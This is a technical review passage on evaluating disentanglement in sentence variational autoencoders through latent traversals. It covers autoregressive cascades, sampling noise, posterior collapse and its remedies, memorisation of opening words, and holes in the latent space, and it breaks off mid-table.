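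Whether such a cascade counts as entanglement depends on the purpose of the test. A control meant to change only number is faulty if it also changes the subject matter, whatever the cause. But if the test is meant to find out what information the variable carries, it would be wrong to conclude from the cascade that the variable carries subject matter.

An autoregressive decoder can't revise earlier words. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026), a paper on current large language models, describes how a small deviation at an early token can alter the probabilities of all later tokens. Training can make this worse for a sentence VAE. Bowman and colleagues trained their decoder to predict each word given the correct previous word, but in a traversal it has to continue from words it has generated. Zhang and colleagues name both autoregressive decoding and this training method as possible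 confounders in their tests of disentanglement.

The cascade can also run from right to left. Bowman and colleagues' models for the e-book sentences generated each sentence from the last word to the first, so the earliest choices were the words near the end. On one of their paths, several neighbouring sentences end in "she said" while the quoted speech changes. This would be expected if the decoder generates the ending first, though the phrase is also very common in fiction.

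Li, Peng and Lin (2021), in *On the Latent Holes of VAEs for Text Generation*, give an extreme example from a recurrent VAE. They moved through the latent space in steps of a hundredth of the smallest encoder standard deviation. Two neighbouring regions gave "a crowd smiles at people" and "an old man plays with his dogs". Their algorithm searches for unusually large jumps, so this pair is not typical. They attribute such jumps to discontinuities in the latent space, but a similar pair could appear even where the probabilities change smoothly, if a tiny step changes the first word and that changes the words after it.

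The position of a switch also depends on the decoding rule. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, which doesn't always give the most probable sentence. At $z = 0.4$ in the first decoder, "he" has probability 0.60 and "they" has 0.40. If the most probable continuation has probability 0.5 after "he" and 0.9 after "they", the complete sentences have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.36. Greedy decoding produces the sentence with "he". A rule that found the most probable sentence would produce the one with "they", and would switch at about $z = 0.35$ instead of 0.5.

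### When the decoder samples

In sampled decoding, the decoder draws each token at random according to its probability, so decoding the same $z$ twice can give two different sentences. At $z = 0$ in either he/they decoder, two draws give different pronouns 21 per cent of the time. Longer sentences have more tokens that can differ. If the most probable token has probability 0.9 at each of ten steps, a sample matches the greedy sentence 35 per cent of the time.

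A pronoun change in a single sampled row is therefore poor evidence that the variable affects the pronoun. With the second decoder, where it does, a row of five samples contains at least one "they" 51 per cent of the time. If the variable had no effect and the probability of "they" stayed at 0.12 throughout, the figure would be 47 per cent.

*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* uses the difference in log-probability between a sampled token and the greedy choice to measure how far the sample departs from that choice. Drawing "they" instead of "he" at $z = 0$ gives a difference of $\log(0.88/0.12)$, or about 2. These differences add up over the sentence, and each departure can also start a cascade of changes in later tokens.

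The problem affects published traversals. *Toward Controlled Generation of Text* (2017) trained a recurrent VAE with extra variables for sentiment and tense. It shows the effect of the tense variable by changing it while keeping the rest of the latent vector fixed. One row begins with "i thought the movie was too bland" and ends with "i guess the film will have been too bland". The tense changes as intended, but "movie" also becomes "film". The paper describes generation as sampling a token at each step, so the new noun could be a chance draw. It could also result from the earlier words or directly from the tense variable, and one row isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

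Greedy decoding removes the first possibility, which is a good reason to use it for traversals. But repeated sampling can reveal effects that greedy decoding does not show. With 100 samples at each of the five values of $z$, the second decoder would produce "they" about 6, 8, 12, 17 and 23 times, a clear trend even though the greedy row is flat.

### What counts as one change

Even without any randomness, it can be hard to decide whether a row of sentences shows one property changing. Mercatali and Freitas (2021), in *Disentangling Generative Factors in Natural Language with Discrete Variational Autoencoders*, list nine factors for an artificial corpus of English sentences. Eight of them have only two or three values:

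| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Tense | past, present, future |
| Person | first, second, third |
| Number of the subject | singular, plural |
| Number of the object | singular, plural |
| Gender | male, female |
| Negation | affirmative, negative |
| Sentence type | declarative, interrogative |
| Verb style | gerund, infinitive |

The ninth, the combination of verb and object, has 1,100 values with no natural order. Mercatali and Freitas conclude that discrete latent variables suit text better than continuous ones.

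A traversal over sentences therefore shows no gradual change. In a row of seven squares of increasing size, all six comparisons between neighbours show an increase. If a row of seven sentences goes from singular to plural, only one comparison is informative, and adding steps only locates the switch more precisely. The variable may control grammatical number, or it may have caused this one switch by accident, and the only way to find out is to repeat the traversal from more base points.

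Because of grammatical agreement, changing one factor often requires changing several words. Making "he has hurt himself" plural gives "they have hurt themselves", which changes three of the four words. A decoder that wrote "they has hurt himself" would change fewer words but produce a worse sentence. Having the fewest changed words is therefore the wrong standard for a clean row.

Shen and colleagues' attempts to change tense by adding a fixed vector show that this method can change too little or too much. Given a review with two clauses, "the staff is rude" and "the dr. does not spend time with you", one model changed "is" to "was" but left "does" unchanged. Another changed both verbs but also replaced "spend time" with "make time".

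Changing "he" to "they" also affects more than number, because "they" doesn't indicate gender. Changing the variable for number therefore removes the gender from this sentence, however well the model separates the two factors.

Every image in the shapes dataset has a size and a position, but a sentence may lack a factor. The generated sentences in *Toward Controlled Generation of Text* include "too bland" and "highly watchable", which have no verb and therefore no tense. In one of Zhang and colleagues' artificial corpora, adjectives, adverbs and prepositions are optional. If the base point decodes to "dogs need cats", a variable that selects the adverb has no adverb to change. Traversing that variable may leave the sentence unchanged, even though the variable works perfectly in other sentences, or the decoder may insert an adverb and change the structure. Tests of a factor should therefore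 start from sentences that contain it.

**Distance.** For images, a program can subtract one picture from another and measure the difference. Researchers have no equally accepted measure for sentences. Shen and colleagues use edit distance, the smallest number of words one must insert, delete or replace to turn one sentence into the other, divided by the length of the longer sentence. It gives odd results for factors:

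| Change from "he is late" | Edit distance | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| they are late | 0.67 | number, with gender lost |
| he is dead | 0.33 | the whole point of the sentence |
| he is not late | 0.25 | negation |

The largest distance belongs to the change that affects the message least.

Li and colleagues needed a distance between outputs for their search and considered several based on the decoder's probabilities. They rejected cross-entropy because the distance between two sentences can depend on which one it is measured from. A symmetric alternative becomes uninformative when the two distributions don't overlap, which often happens with text. They settled on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. This distance is a usable measure of the size of a jump, but it doesn't identify which factor changed.

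### Whether a parser can judge the row

Mercatali and Freitas see the discreteness of text as an advantage. A sentence's tense is past or present and its subject is singular or plural, and a parser, a program that analyses grammar, can often identify these features. They used one to extract gender, tense, negation and the grammatical number of the subject and object from restaurant reviews. Doing the same for photographs would require a person or a trained classifier to judge each image. Changing one variable in text can also leave the unaffected words exactly the same. Their model turned "you will not attend the party" into "you did not attend the party", a cleaner change than in most rows of decoded faces, where other features blur or shift a little.

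The parser can identify tense exactly only where the grammar is clear. "They put it away" could be past or present. In a sentence with two clauses, a program that checks only the main verb may miss a second verb in the wrong tense. A poor decoder may also produce text so ungrammatical that its tense can only be guessed.

A more serious difficulty is that the parser checks whether the intended factor changed, while disentanglement also requires everything else to stay the same. Shen and colleagues evaluated their changes of tense with the parser, which checked only the tense, and with human judges, who also assessed whether the result was faithful to the original. The judges saw 200 sentences and set aside 34 whose tense they considered unsuitable for changing.

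| Model | Correct tense, by parser | Success, by human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising autoencoder | 50% | 45% |
| β-VAE | 49% | 31% |

The two models were almost equal by the parser's count, but the human judges found a clear difference, mainly, it seems, because the β-VAE changed too much besides the tense. For example, it turned "i enjoy hanging out in their hookah lounge" into "i made up out in the backyard springs salad", which can pass the parser's test because the verb is in the past tense.

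More parsing solves part of the problem. A program can check every factor on Mercatali and Freitas's list and reject a row if a second one changes. That would catch a variable that changes person along with number, but it wouldn't catch "movie" becoming "film", or a lounge becoming a salad, because the list covers only grammatical factors and not the meanings of nouns. A parser can check whether the tense changed, but a reader still has to compare the remaining words, allowing for those that grammar required to change.

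## When the decoder ignores the variable or uses it for the opening words

Reading a row of sentences makes sense only if the decoder uses the latent vector, and the decoder of a sentence VAE trained without special measures usually doesn't. In almost all of their early runs, Bowman and colleagues saw the KL term fall to zero, which leaves an ordinary language model with an unused input.

### How a model comes to ignore its code

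Suppose the training text consists of two equally common sentences, "he was tired" and "they were married". A code that identifies the sentence carries log 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms), so it adds at least 0.69 to the KL penalty. The saving in reconstruction loss depends on the decoder:

| Decoder | Loss without $z$ | Loss with $z$ | Net gain after the KL penalty |
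|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts each word separately | 2.08 | 0 | up to 1.39 |
| Predicts each word from the earlier ones | 0.69 | 0 | 0 at best |

The first decoder has to make three predictions, and the code helps with each. The second has to predict only the first word, because "he" or "they" determines the rest. In that case, the code saves exactly as many bits as it takes to send the code, so any inefficiency in the encoder results in a net loss.

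Training then tends to go wrong in four steps:

1. At first the codes are mostly noise, so the decoder improves fastest by learning which words follow which.
2. The better it gets at this, the less the code can save, and the KL penalty pushes the encoder's distributions towards the prior.
3. Once $p(x|z)$ no longer depends on $z$, the true posterior is $p(z|x) = p(z)\,p(x|z)/p(x) = p(z)$. The encoder can match it perfectly by returning the prior for every sentence, which brings the KL term to zero.
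4. The decoder now sends almost no training signal back to the encoder, so the model stays where it is.

*On Posterior Collapse and Encoder Feature Dispersion in Sequence VAEs* (2019) calls this outcome an undesirable local optimum, which suggests that better training could avoid it. *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that collapse is more than a failure of optimisation. In its analysis, collapse begins when the decoder's variance exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, which is the variance in the direction where the data vary most. A decoder that outputs word probabilities has no such variance, so the threshold doesn't apply directly to text. But the two-sentence example also suggests that optimisation isn't the only cause, since even perfect training would not make the second decoder use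 $z$.

### Traversing a collapsed model

Pelsmaeker and Aziz (2019), in *Effective Estimation of Deep Generative Language Models*, trained a sentence VAE on newspaper text without any remedy to keep the decoder from ignoring the latent variable. When they decoded random latent vectors greedily, they got the same sentence every time, beginning "The company said it expects to report net income". A traversal of any variable would repeat that sentence at every step.

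Such a row contains no unwanted changes, but that is no sign of disentanglement, because it contains no intended change either.

When Pelsmaeker and Aziz sampled words instead, the same model produced varied and mostly grammatical sentences, so a sampled traversal could hide the collapse.

One can check for collapse without decoding any sentences by giving the decoder another sentence's latent vector and seeing whether the predicted word probabilities change. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026) describes this test on a small VAE. Under a strong KL penalty, the swap barely changed the probabilities. It changed them more in a version that kept more information in the latent vector.

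Scores based on the encoder's means can hide the fact that the decoder ignores a variable. Bosc and Vincent (2020), in *Do sequence-to-sequence VAEs learn global features of sentences?*, trained a classifier to recover the sentiment of reviews from a collapsed VAE with a KL term of 0.0002. The classifier reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 81.5 per cent using the means, but did no better than chance using random draws, which are what the decoder receives in training. If a single variable accounted for that KL term, its mean would be only about 0.02 from zero, while the noise around it has a standard deviation of 1. A classifier can detect such small differences when there is no noise, but the decoder never learned to use them.

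### The remedies and their costs

**KL annealing** starts training with a weight of zero on the KL term and gradually raises it to 1, so the encoder can learn to store information before the full penalty applies. Bowman and colleagues combined this with word dropout, which hides some of the preceding words from the decoder during training. On the Penn Treebank, a standard newspaper corpus, their model stored 2 nats of information in the code and had a total loss of 101, compared with 100 for a plain language model.

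Annealing is unreliable, though. Pelsmaeker and Aziz quote results for two larger corpora in which annealed models collapsed completely. Reconstruction can also be poor. In *Eval all, trust a few, do wrong to none*, Cífka, Severyn and colleagues (2018) measured how closely decoded sentences matched the originals using BLEU, which scores shared word sequences from 0 to 100. Two VAEs with annealing and word dropout scored 10 and 2, while an autoencoder that replaces the KL term with adversarial training scored 51. At a BLEU of 2, the sentence at the base point has almost nothing in common with the one the researcher encoded.

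**Free bits** remove the penalty below a chosen amount $\lambda$, by replacing the KL term with

$$\max\big(\lambda,\ \mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))\big).$$

With $\lambda = 5$, the objective doesn't penalize the first 5 nats of KL divergence, summed over all the latent variables. The original version gives each of the $K$ variables its own allowance of $\lambda/K$. The choice affects traversals because a shared allowance lets a few variables use all of it while the others collapse, whereas separate allowances encourage every variable to carry information, whether or not the data have that many factors. Bosc and Vincent point out that separate allowances trivially raise the number of active variables, and they see no evidence that a higher number is better.

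Pelsmaeker and Aziz compared several remedies on the Penn Treebank. Perplexity is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The last column shows how much more often the model predicts the next word correctly with the sentence's own code than with a random one.

| Training | KL term (nats) | Perplexity | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.0 | 105.7 | 0.0 |
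| Annealing | 3.3 | 103.7 | 6.0 |
| Word dropout, gradually reduced | 0.0 | 102.5 | 0.0 |
| Free bits | 5.0 | 101.9 | 5.8 |

Five nats do no harm here, but that is small compared with the remaining 113 nats of reconstruction loss. Pelsmaeker and Aziz found that the fit worsened quickly when they aimed for more than about 20 nats.

**A target capacity** holds the KL term near a chosen value $C$ by penalising $|\mathrm{KL} - C|$. Prokhorov, Shareghi and colleagues (2019), in *On the Importance of the Kullback-Leibler Divergence Term in Variational Autoencoders*, kept the term within 1 nat of $C$ in all their experiments. With $C = 3$ on children's books, greedy decoding at seven points between two random codes gave five different sentences. With $C = 100$, all seven sentences differed but made little sense ("it will it, all her").

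They also encoded each sentence in pairs such as "the author laughs" and "the author laugh", and compared the probabilities the decoder then gave the two sentences. For simple cases of agreement, the model with $C = 3$ gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability 81 per cent of the time, whichever sentence it had encoded. The model with $C = 100$ did so 100 per cent of the time after encoding the grammatical sentence and 23 per cent of the time after encoding the ungrammatical one. A KL term above zero therefore doesn't guarantee that the code has much influence on the words.

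**Pretraining** begins with a plain autoencoder, which has no KL term to make it collapse. The second step resets the decoder and trains the whole model as a VAE. This takes two training runs and doesn't prevent collapse by itself, since the collapsed model whose means revealed the sentiment had been pretrained this way. Bosc and Vincent combined pretraining with free bits and found that resetting the decoder improved the codes considerably.

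### Where in the sentence the code helps

All these remedies make the model store something in $z$, but none specifies what. Bowman and colleagues hoped $z$ would store properties of the whole sentence, such as topic and style. Bosc and Vincent tested this on four collections of short English texts, each with about 100,000 training examples: news (AGNews), product reviews (Amazon), questions (Yahoo) and business reviews (Yelp). Each text has a label for its topic or sentiment.

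They trained recurrent VAEs with free bits of 2 or 8 nats, and a plain language model of the same size as the decoder. Since a collapsed VAE behaves like the plain model, any improvement over it must come from the code. They computed the improvement separately for each position $i$ in sentences of 15 words:

$$\frac{\max\big(r_{\text{plain}}(i) - r_{\text{VAE}}(i),\ 0\big)}{r_{\text{plain}}(i)},$$

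where $r(i)$ is the average loss on the word at that position.

On all four datasets, the gains were concentrated on the first few words and near the end of the sentence. With 8 nats, the loss at those positions fell by around half. On Yelp with 2 nats, the VAE did worse than the plain model between positions 6 and 13. The gain near the end reflects sentence length, because the second-last token in the Yelp reviews is a punctuation mark, and knowing its position means knowing the length.

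In this test the decoder always receives the correct preceding words, so information about the first word can't help it predict the second. Bosc and Vincent conclude that a gain in prediction at one position comes mostly from information about the word in that position. But a variable that encoded the topic would also help most at the start, before any word has revealed the topic, so they needed a second test.

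They encoded and decoded test texts and counted how often the first word and the length came back unchanged. For comparison, they calculated the score that an ideal code holding only the label would get, by always guessing the most common first word and length for that label.

| Dataset | First word, VAE | First word, label only | Length, VAE | Length, label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 29.6% | 12.9% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
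| Amazon | 42.4% | 14.0% | 13.0% | 0% |
| Yahoo | 56.6% | 11.3% | 17.1% | 4.9% |
| Yelp | 53.0% | 14.1% | 33.7% | 9.7% |

The VAE recovered the first word 2 to 5 times as often as a guess based only on the label. The result for length is weaker, and on AGNews it is reversed. The comparison also slightly favors the paper's conclusion, because the labels contain at most 2.3 nats and the VAE could store 8. A code that divided the texts into finer topics would also beat the label-only guess.

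### Codes that depend less on the opening

Their next experiment deals with that objection, because it compares models with the same 8 nats. Bosc and Vincent tried three changes:

- **Bag-of-words encoder.** The encoder receives the words without their order.
- **Unigram decoder.** During the first stage, the decoder predicts one set of word probabilities for the whole text, so it gains nothing special from the first word. They then freeze the encoder and train an ordinary recurrent decoder.
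- **Pretrained language model.** A language model trained on the same dataset serves as a frozen encoder, and its internal states are averaged over the sentence.

In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of first words recovered. The second measures how well a classifier's label for the decoded text agrees with the original label.

| Dataset | Standard VAE | Bag-of-words encoder | Unigram decoder first | Pretrained language model |
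|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 30 / 80 | 19 / 78 | 14 / 82 | 22 / 79 |
| Amazon | 42 / 25 | 33 / 34 | 22 / 34 | 38 / 36 |
| Yahoo | 57 / 24 | 49 / 27 | 38 / 27 | 52 / 27 |
| Yelp | 53 / 82 | 36 / 82 | 32 / 81 | 48 / 82 |

All three changes reduce the share of first words recovered without losing much agreement, and on Amazon and Yahoo they improve agreement. The standard VAE was therefore using part of its capacity for the opening words. The first two changes raise perplexity by roughly one unit, while the pretrained model barely raises it but also reduces memorisation the least. None of the changes eliminates memorisation, and even the unigram version recovers 38 per cent of first words on Yahoo.

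Agreement hardly improves on the datasets where the opening words already indicate the label. A classifier given only the first three words reached 81 per cent of the full classifier's score on AGNews and 85 per cent on Yelp, but 61 per cent on Amazon and 30 per cent on Yahoo. News items often begin with the name of a country, a company or a team.

One of their selected examples begins with a report about Michael Owen and an England World Cup qualifier. The standard VAE returned "Michael Owen will be sidelined for the rest of the season". The version with a unigram decoder produced a sentence about the England coach and a qualifier against Wales. The first output kept Owen's name but not the story, although a classifier would label both outputs as sport.

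### What this does to a traversal

Suppose a variable in a news model mainly selects the opening word. Changing it replaces a footballer's name with a company's, and the decoder continues with text about quarterly earnings. A reader who sees sport turn into business would label the variable "topic", and a topic classifier would also detect the change. Similarly, a variable that controls length could be mistaken for one that controls style if short sentences look blunt and long ones elaborate.

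When a traversal changes the middle of a sentence a lot, those changes probably result from changes to the opening words. This is an inference from Bosc and Vincent's position-by-position losses, which show that the code helped little with the middle of the sentence once the decoder had the correct opening. They measured reconstruction, not the effect of moving one variable.

Zhang (2020), in *Understanding the Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders*, provides traversals that fit this account. The model is a recurrent VAE trained on children's books with a target capacity of 15 nats. Moving one of its informative variables gave sentences with these openings:

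| Value | Opening |
|---|---|
| 2.41 | take the path, he cried |
| 1.63 | when all was ready, the … did not come |
| 0.85 | when all was ready, they set out |
| 0.06 | in fact, they were all so busy |
| −0.72 | then he got up |

Two neighbouring sentences in the traversal share an opening phrase and then diverge, so the variable affects more than the first word. Elsewhere, the opening and the rest of the sentence change together, and it is hard to name any property that changes steadily. Zhang did not repeat the traversal with a fixed opening, so the variable's direct effect on the later words is unknown.

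Zhang also trained models on permutations of ten artificial words, in which every word is equally common at every position. The models still recovered the first few words best, so the preference doesn't depend on how English sentences begin. But the first word is still the hardest to predict because there are ten possibilities, while the last is always the one word left over. The models seem to use the code for the words that are hardest to predict from the preceding ones. An early mistake also displaces later words, which exaggerates the pattern.

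### Collapse in newer models

Pretrained language models are much stronger decoders than these recurrent networks, so they depend even less on the code. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) reports that Optimus, a VAE built from the pretrained models BERT and GPT-2, avoids collapse only with a KL weight that repeatedly rises and resets, which makes training unstable. The paper's own model, T5VQVAE, builds on pretrained T5 and replaces the continuous vector with entries from a learned table.

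Collapse also affects recent text models that don't start from a pretrained one. Shao and colleagues found that some variables in their four-token autoencoder collapsed to pure noise, which disrupted the language model they trained on its codes. They prevented this with a minimum KL allowance for each variable, much like the original free bits. *E-MoE* (2026) describes a diffusion language model, which fills in a text over several passes. The model's latent vector stayed close to collapse despite annealing, with a KL term that settled at 0.14 nats per token, or about 18 nats for a passage of 128 tokens.

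Memorisation has been studied less, and nobody seems to have repeated Bosc and Vincent's position-by-position comparison on a VAE built from a large pretrained language model. Training should still favour storing the opening words in the latent variable, because the decoder has no preceding words from which to predict the first one, but how strongly this affects such models is an open question.

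## When a traversal leaves the region the decoder has learned

During training, a decoder receives only codes that the encoder has produced from real examples. With $N$ training examples $x_1, \dots, x_N$, these codes follow the aggregated posterior

$$q(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} q_\phi(z|x_n).$$

A traversal overwrites one coordinate of a code, so the result may be unlike any code from training. *Taming VAEs* (2018) points out that the training objective doesn't constrain the decoder where the encoder places almost no density. The output there depends on how the network extrapolates. *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders* (2018) describes "holes" in the aggregated posterior as regions where its density is very low but the prior's density is high.

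### Ordinary values in an unusual combination

A traversal can leave the region the decoder has learned even when each variable stays within a sensible range. Suppose that a model of restaurant reviews has two latent variables. $z_1$ is positive for praise and negative for complaints, and $z_2$ is positive for food and negative for service. The training data contain praise for food, complaints about food and complaints about service in equal numbers, but no praise for service. The codes then form three clusters, centred at (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Let each cluster have a standard deviation of 0.3 in both directions.

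Now start from a complaint about service, at (−1, −1), and traverse $z_1$. The table gives the logarithm of the density at each step, relative to the base point:

| $z_1$ (with $z_2 = -1$) | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Aggregated posterior | 0 | −1.4 | −5.6 | −12.5 | −21.5 |

The two ends of the row are equally likely under the prior, but under the aggregated posterior the density is about two billion times lower at the far end than at the start. The traversal can therefore fail even though both variables encode their factors cleanly, because training never required the decoder to write praise for service. If the traversal started from a complaint about food, the same change to $z_1$ would end among the codes of real texts.

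The KL penalty doesn't rule out gaps in the latent space. *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation* (Kalinin, 2026) shows that in an ideally trained VAE each latent variable has mean 0 and variance 1 across the dataset, but separate clusters can also meet these conditions.

A decoder can still work in a hole in the latent space. For example, Träuble and colleagues' image models reconstructed combinations of size and viewing angle that had almost no chance of occurring in training.

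### Changing the sentiment of a review

Xu, Cheung and Cao (2019), in *On Variational Learning of Controllable Representations for Text without Supervision*, found a text model that performed much worse. They trained a β-VAE with 80 latent variables, β = 0.35 and a recurrent encoder and decoder on Yelp restaurant reviews, updating the encoder more aggressively than usual to counter posterior collapse. They then tried to classify each review's sentiment from one variable at a time, by checking whether that variable was above or below its average. One variable predicted the sentiment correctly about 75 per cent of the time, while the others were near chance, at 50 per cent.

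To reverse the sentiment, they moved this variable by one standard deviation, by two, or to the smallest or largest value in the training data. A randomly selected example shows the results:

| Move | Decoded sentence |
|---|---|
| Original review | the pizza is offered without toppings and it 's lacking in flavor |
| One standard deviation | the pizza is offered in toppings and it 's lacking in pittsburgh sauce |
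| Two standard deviations | the pizza is more than fresh and your food is lacking in flavor |
| Extreme value | the service is a great cut and the food is top notch in charlotte |

After the small move, the text is still a complaint. The largest move produces praise, but the text no longer mentions pizza. The variable takes even this value somewhere in the training data, so checking its range would not have caught the problem.

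The averages follow the same pattern. In the next table, accuracy is the percentage of outputs that a separate classifier assigns to the intended sentiment, and BLEU measures overlap with the original review.

| Model | Move | Accuracy | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | one standard deviation | 51.0 | 4.0 |
| β-VAE | two standard deviations | 78.4 | 1.5 |
| β-VAE | extreme value | 98.2 | 0.6 |
| β-VAE, aggressive encoder training | one standard deviation | 26.8 | 27.9 |
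| β-VAE, aggressive encoder training | two standard deviations | 57.5 | 11.7 |
| β-VAE, aggressive encoder training | extreme value | 88.1 | 4.6 |
| CP-VAE (their remedy) | to a learned sentiment vector | 60.2 | 33.7 |

A good rewrite also loses some word overlap with the original. When people rewrote sentences to reverse the sentiment, their versions scored 70.1 for accuracy and 25.3 for BLEU, which measures that overlap. High accuracy alone doesn't show that a rewrite is good, because a model can achieve it by always writing "Great!" or "Terrible!", as Xu and colleagues saw when β was large.

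### The evidence for holes

Xu and colleagues suspected that the moved codes were landing in holes in the aggregated posterior. They estimated this distribution by averaging the encoder's normal distributions for all the training reviews. They then compared its density at the codes of 1,000 test reviews before and after each move, and found that larger moves lowered the density more.

This shows that large moves reach sparsely populated regions, but not that these regions are gaps. Even in a single normal distribution, which has no gaps, moving one variable from 0 to 3 standard deviations lowers the log-density by 4.5.

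Their other analysis looks for gaps directly. It uses the mapper algorithm, which turns a cloud of points into a graph:

1. Draw 100,000 codes and keep the first 16 variables of each.
2. Add up the 16 values of each code, and divide the range of these sums into overlapping intervals.
3. Within each interval, group the codes that lie close together.
4. Draw a dot for each group, and join two dots if their groups share a code.

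If the codes occupy one connected region, the dots should form one connected graph. They did for a β-VAE trained on images of handwritten characters, apart from some noise at the finest scale, but the text model's graph split into many separate pieces at every scale.

Dropping variables can merge separate regions but can't split a connected one. Keeping only 16 of the text model's 80 variables therefore doesn't explain why its region appears in separate pieces, though the same shortcut could hide gaps in the image model. The grouping step is a greater concern, because at a fixed radius a more thinly spread cloud of points breaks into more groups even if it has no real gaps. Xu and colleagues varied the number of intervals but give a single grouping radius, 0.1, for all the models.

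Image models also have holes. *Distribution Matching in Variational Inference* (2018) found that VAEs trained on coloured digits, celebrity faces and small photographs failed to match the aggregated posterior to the prior. The consequences may be milder for images, because images can be averaged in a way that sentences can't. Kalinin shows that in a simplified VAE with squared reconstruction error, the best decoder outputs a weighted average of the images whose codes overlap at a point. If those images are two faces, the output is a blurred face.

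Li and colleagues dispute that holes are vacant. They measured the perplexity of decoded sentences under a pretrained language model. For an ordinary VAE trained on Yelp reviews, the average was 428 for sentences decoded from holes, 386 for those from neighbouring points and 18,241 for those from an untrained decoder. They conclude that the holes contain information from the training text.

However, Li and colleagues define a hole differently from Xu and colleagues. *Vacant Holes for Unsupervised Detection of the Outliers in Compact Latent Representation* (2023) gives both definitions. A hole can be a place where nearby codes produce very different outputs, or a region where the prior is dense and the aggregated posterior is not. Li and colleagues used the first definition, searching for jumps in the output inside small cubes around the codes of real sentences. Many of their holes may therefore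 lie in well-populated regions, so their result is weak evidence about the sparse regions that Xu and colleagues had in mind.

### Confining the codes to a triangle

CP-VAE, short for "constrained posterior VAE", keeps part of the code inside a region small enough to fill. It has a block of 16 variables for the property to be controlled and a block of 64 for the rest of the sentence. In the smaller block, the encoder's mean must have the form

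$$\mu = p_1e_1 + p_2e_2 + p_3e_3, \qquad p_i \geq 0, \quad p_1+p_2+p_3 = 1.$$

The vectors $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ are learned, and the encoder computes the weights $p_i$ for each sentence. All the means therefore lie in a triangle with these vectors as its corners (or, with any number of corners, a simplex). A straight line between two points in the triangle stays inside it, so if codes fill the triangle, a move within it can't reach a hole.

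Two additional training terms make this work. One keeps the corners perpendicular and sets their squared length to 100. The mean then adds $50(p_1^2+p_2^2+p_3^2)$, which is at least 16.7 nats, to the KL penalty, so the penalty can't fall to zero. The other term pushes the codes of different sentences apart, which spreads them over the triangle.

To change the sentiment, Xu and colleagues replace the 16-variable code with the corner for the intended sentiment, which they identify from 20 labelled reviews. This changes a whole block, so it isn't a traversal of a single latent variable. The pizza review becomes "the pizza is full of spicy and it 's delicious". On average, CP-VAE changes the sentiment about as often as the two-standard-deviation move in the aggressively trained β-VAE, with nearly three times the BLEU score and hardly any change in the density at the codes.

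They also tried ten corners on news texts and switched corners partway through a sentence. This keeps the opening words fixed, so any change must come from the code's effect on later words. A sentence about the US basketball team winning gold at the Athens Olympics, switched from sports to business, ended "with a surge in crude oil prices". One business sentence did not change when switched to sports or world news.

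These results only partly support the diagnosis. Without the term that spreads the codes, accuracy fell from 60.2 to 12.3, which suggests that coverage matters, but BLEU rose to 49.3. The β-VAE had lost the content when it changed the sentiment. This version kept the content but mostly left the sentiment unchanged. The content probably survives because the block of 64 variables stays the same, whether or not the codes fill the triangle.

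The two blocks also need different inputs. The smaller one receives an average of pretrained word vectors, and the larger one reads the words in order. When the smaller block also read the words in order, all its codes collapsed onto one corner. Xu and colleagues consider this irrelevant, but it means CP-VAE differs from the β-VAE in several ways.

The β-VAE's failure has other possible explanations. A variable that predicts sentiment 75 per cent of the time may hold only part of the information about it, and the other 79 variables could still encode a complaint after that one changes. The pizza could also have disappeared because the decoder wrote "service" instead of "pizza" early on and continued from there. A cleaner test would compare moves of equal length, some ending in dense regions and others in sparse ones.

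### Why informative codes leave holes

A fully collapsed VAE has no holes, because the encoder returns the prior for every sentence. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2022) found in *Improving Variational Autoencoders with Density Gap-based Regularization* that the remedies for collapse create holes. They trained recurrent VAEs with 32 latent variables on Yahoo text and counted how many variables carried information and how many had a distribution across the data that stayed consistent with the prior.

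| Training | KL term (nats) | Informative variables | Variables consistent with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL annealing only | 0.0 | 0 | 32 |
| Free bits, 4 nats | 3.9 | 32 | 32 |
| Free bits, 16 nats | 16.1 | 32 | 8 |
| Free bits, 49 nats | 50.0 | 32 | 0 |
| β = 0.4 | 7.0 | 3 | 31 |
| β = 0.1 | 83.7 | 32 | 0 |
| Density-gap penalty | 70.8 | 32 | 32 |

As the codes store more information, they generally fit the prior less well. *Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs* (2025) likewise notes that in image models, the weight on the KL term controls how severe the holes are.

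The last row shows the method that Zhang, Bai and their co-authors propose. It uses the codes in a training batch to penalise the gap $\log q(z_j)/p(z_j)$ for each variable separately. By this measure, it avoids the trade-off. But a traversal depends on combinations of variables, and two variables that always have equal values can each match the prior perfectly while leaving almost all of the plane they span empty.

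### Neighbouring codes with unrelated sentences

A region with no holes can still be badly organised. Shen and colleagues study adversarial autoencoders, in which a second network is trained to distinguish the encoder's codes from random draws from the prior, and the encoder is trained to make the two indistinguishable. In their experiments, the second network ended up doing no better than guessing.

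An autoencoder with two latent variables was trained on 500 strings of 50 zeros and ones, made by randomly altering five original strings. It reconstructed every string perfectly, but variants of different originals were mixed together in the latent space. When the model was instead trained to recover each string from a copy with some digits randomly flipped, the five families separated.

An example with four sentences shows why. Suppose the sentences form two pairs, each made of similar sentences, and the model must assign them to four latent points that also form two close pairs. Without corruption, every assignment is equally good. If the inputs are corrupted so that similar sentences often turn into each other, the decoder must give a fair probability to both sentences in a pair at each of their latent points, and almost none to the other two sentences. These probabilities can stay nearly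 constant between close points if similar sentences are placed together. Otherwise, they must change sharply over a short distance, which the smoothness condition on the decoder limits.

For real reviews, where the corruption is word deletion, moves along the sentiment direction $v$ gave these averages:

| Model | Distance | Accuracy | BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without deletion | $v$ | 7.2 | 86.0 | 33.7 |
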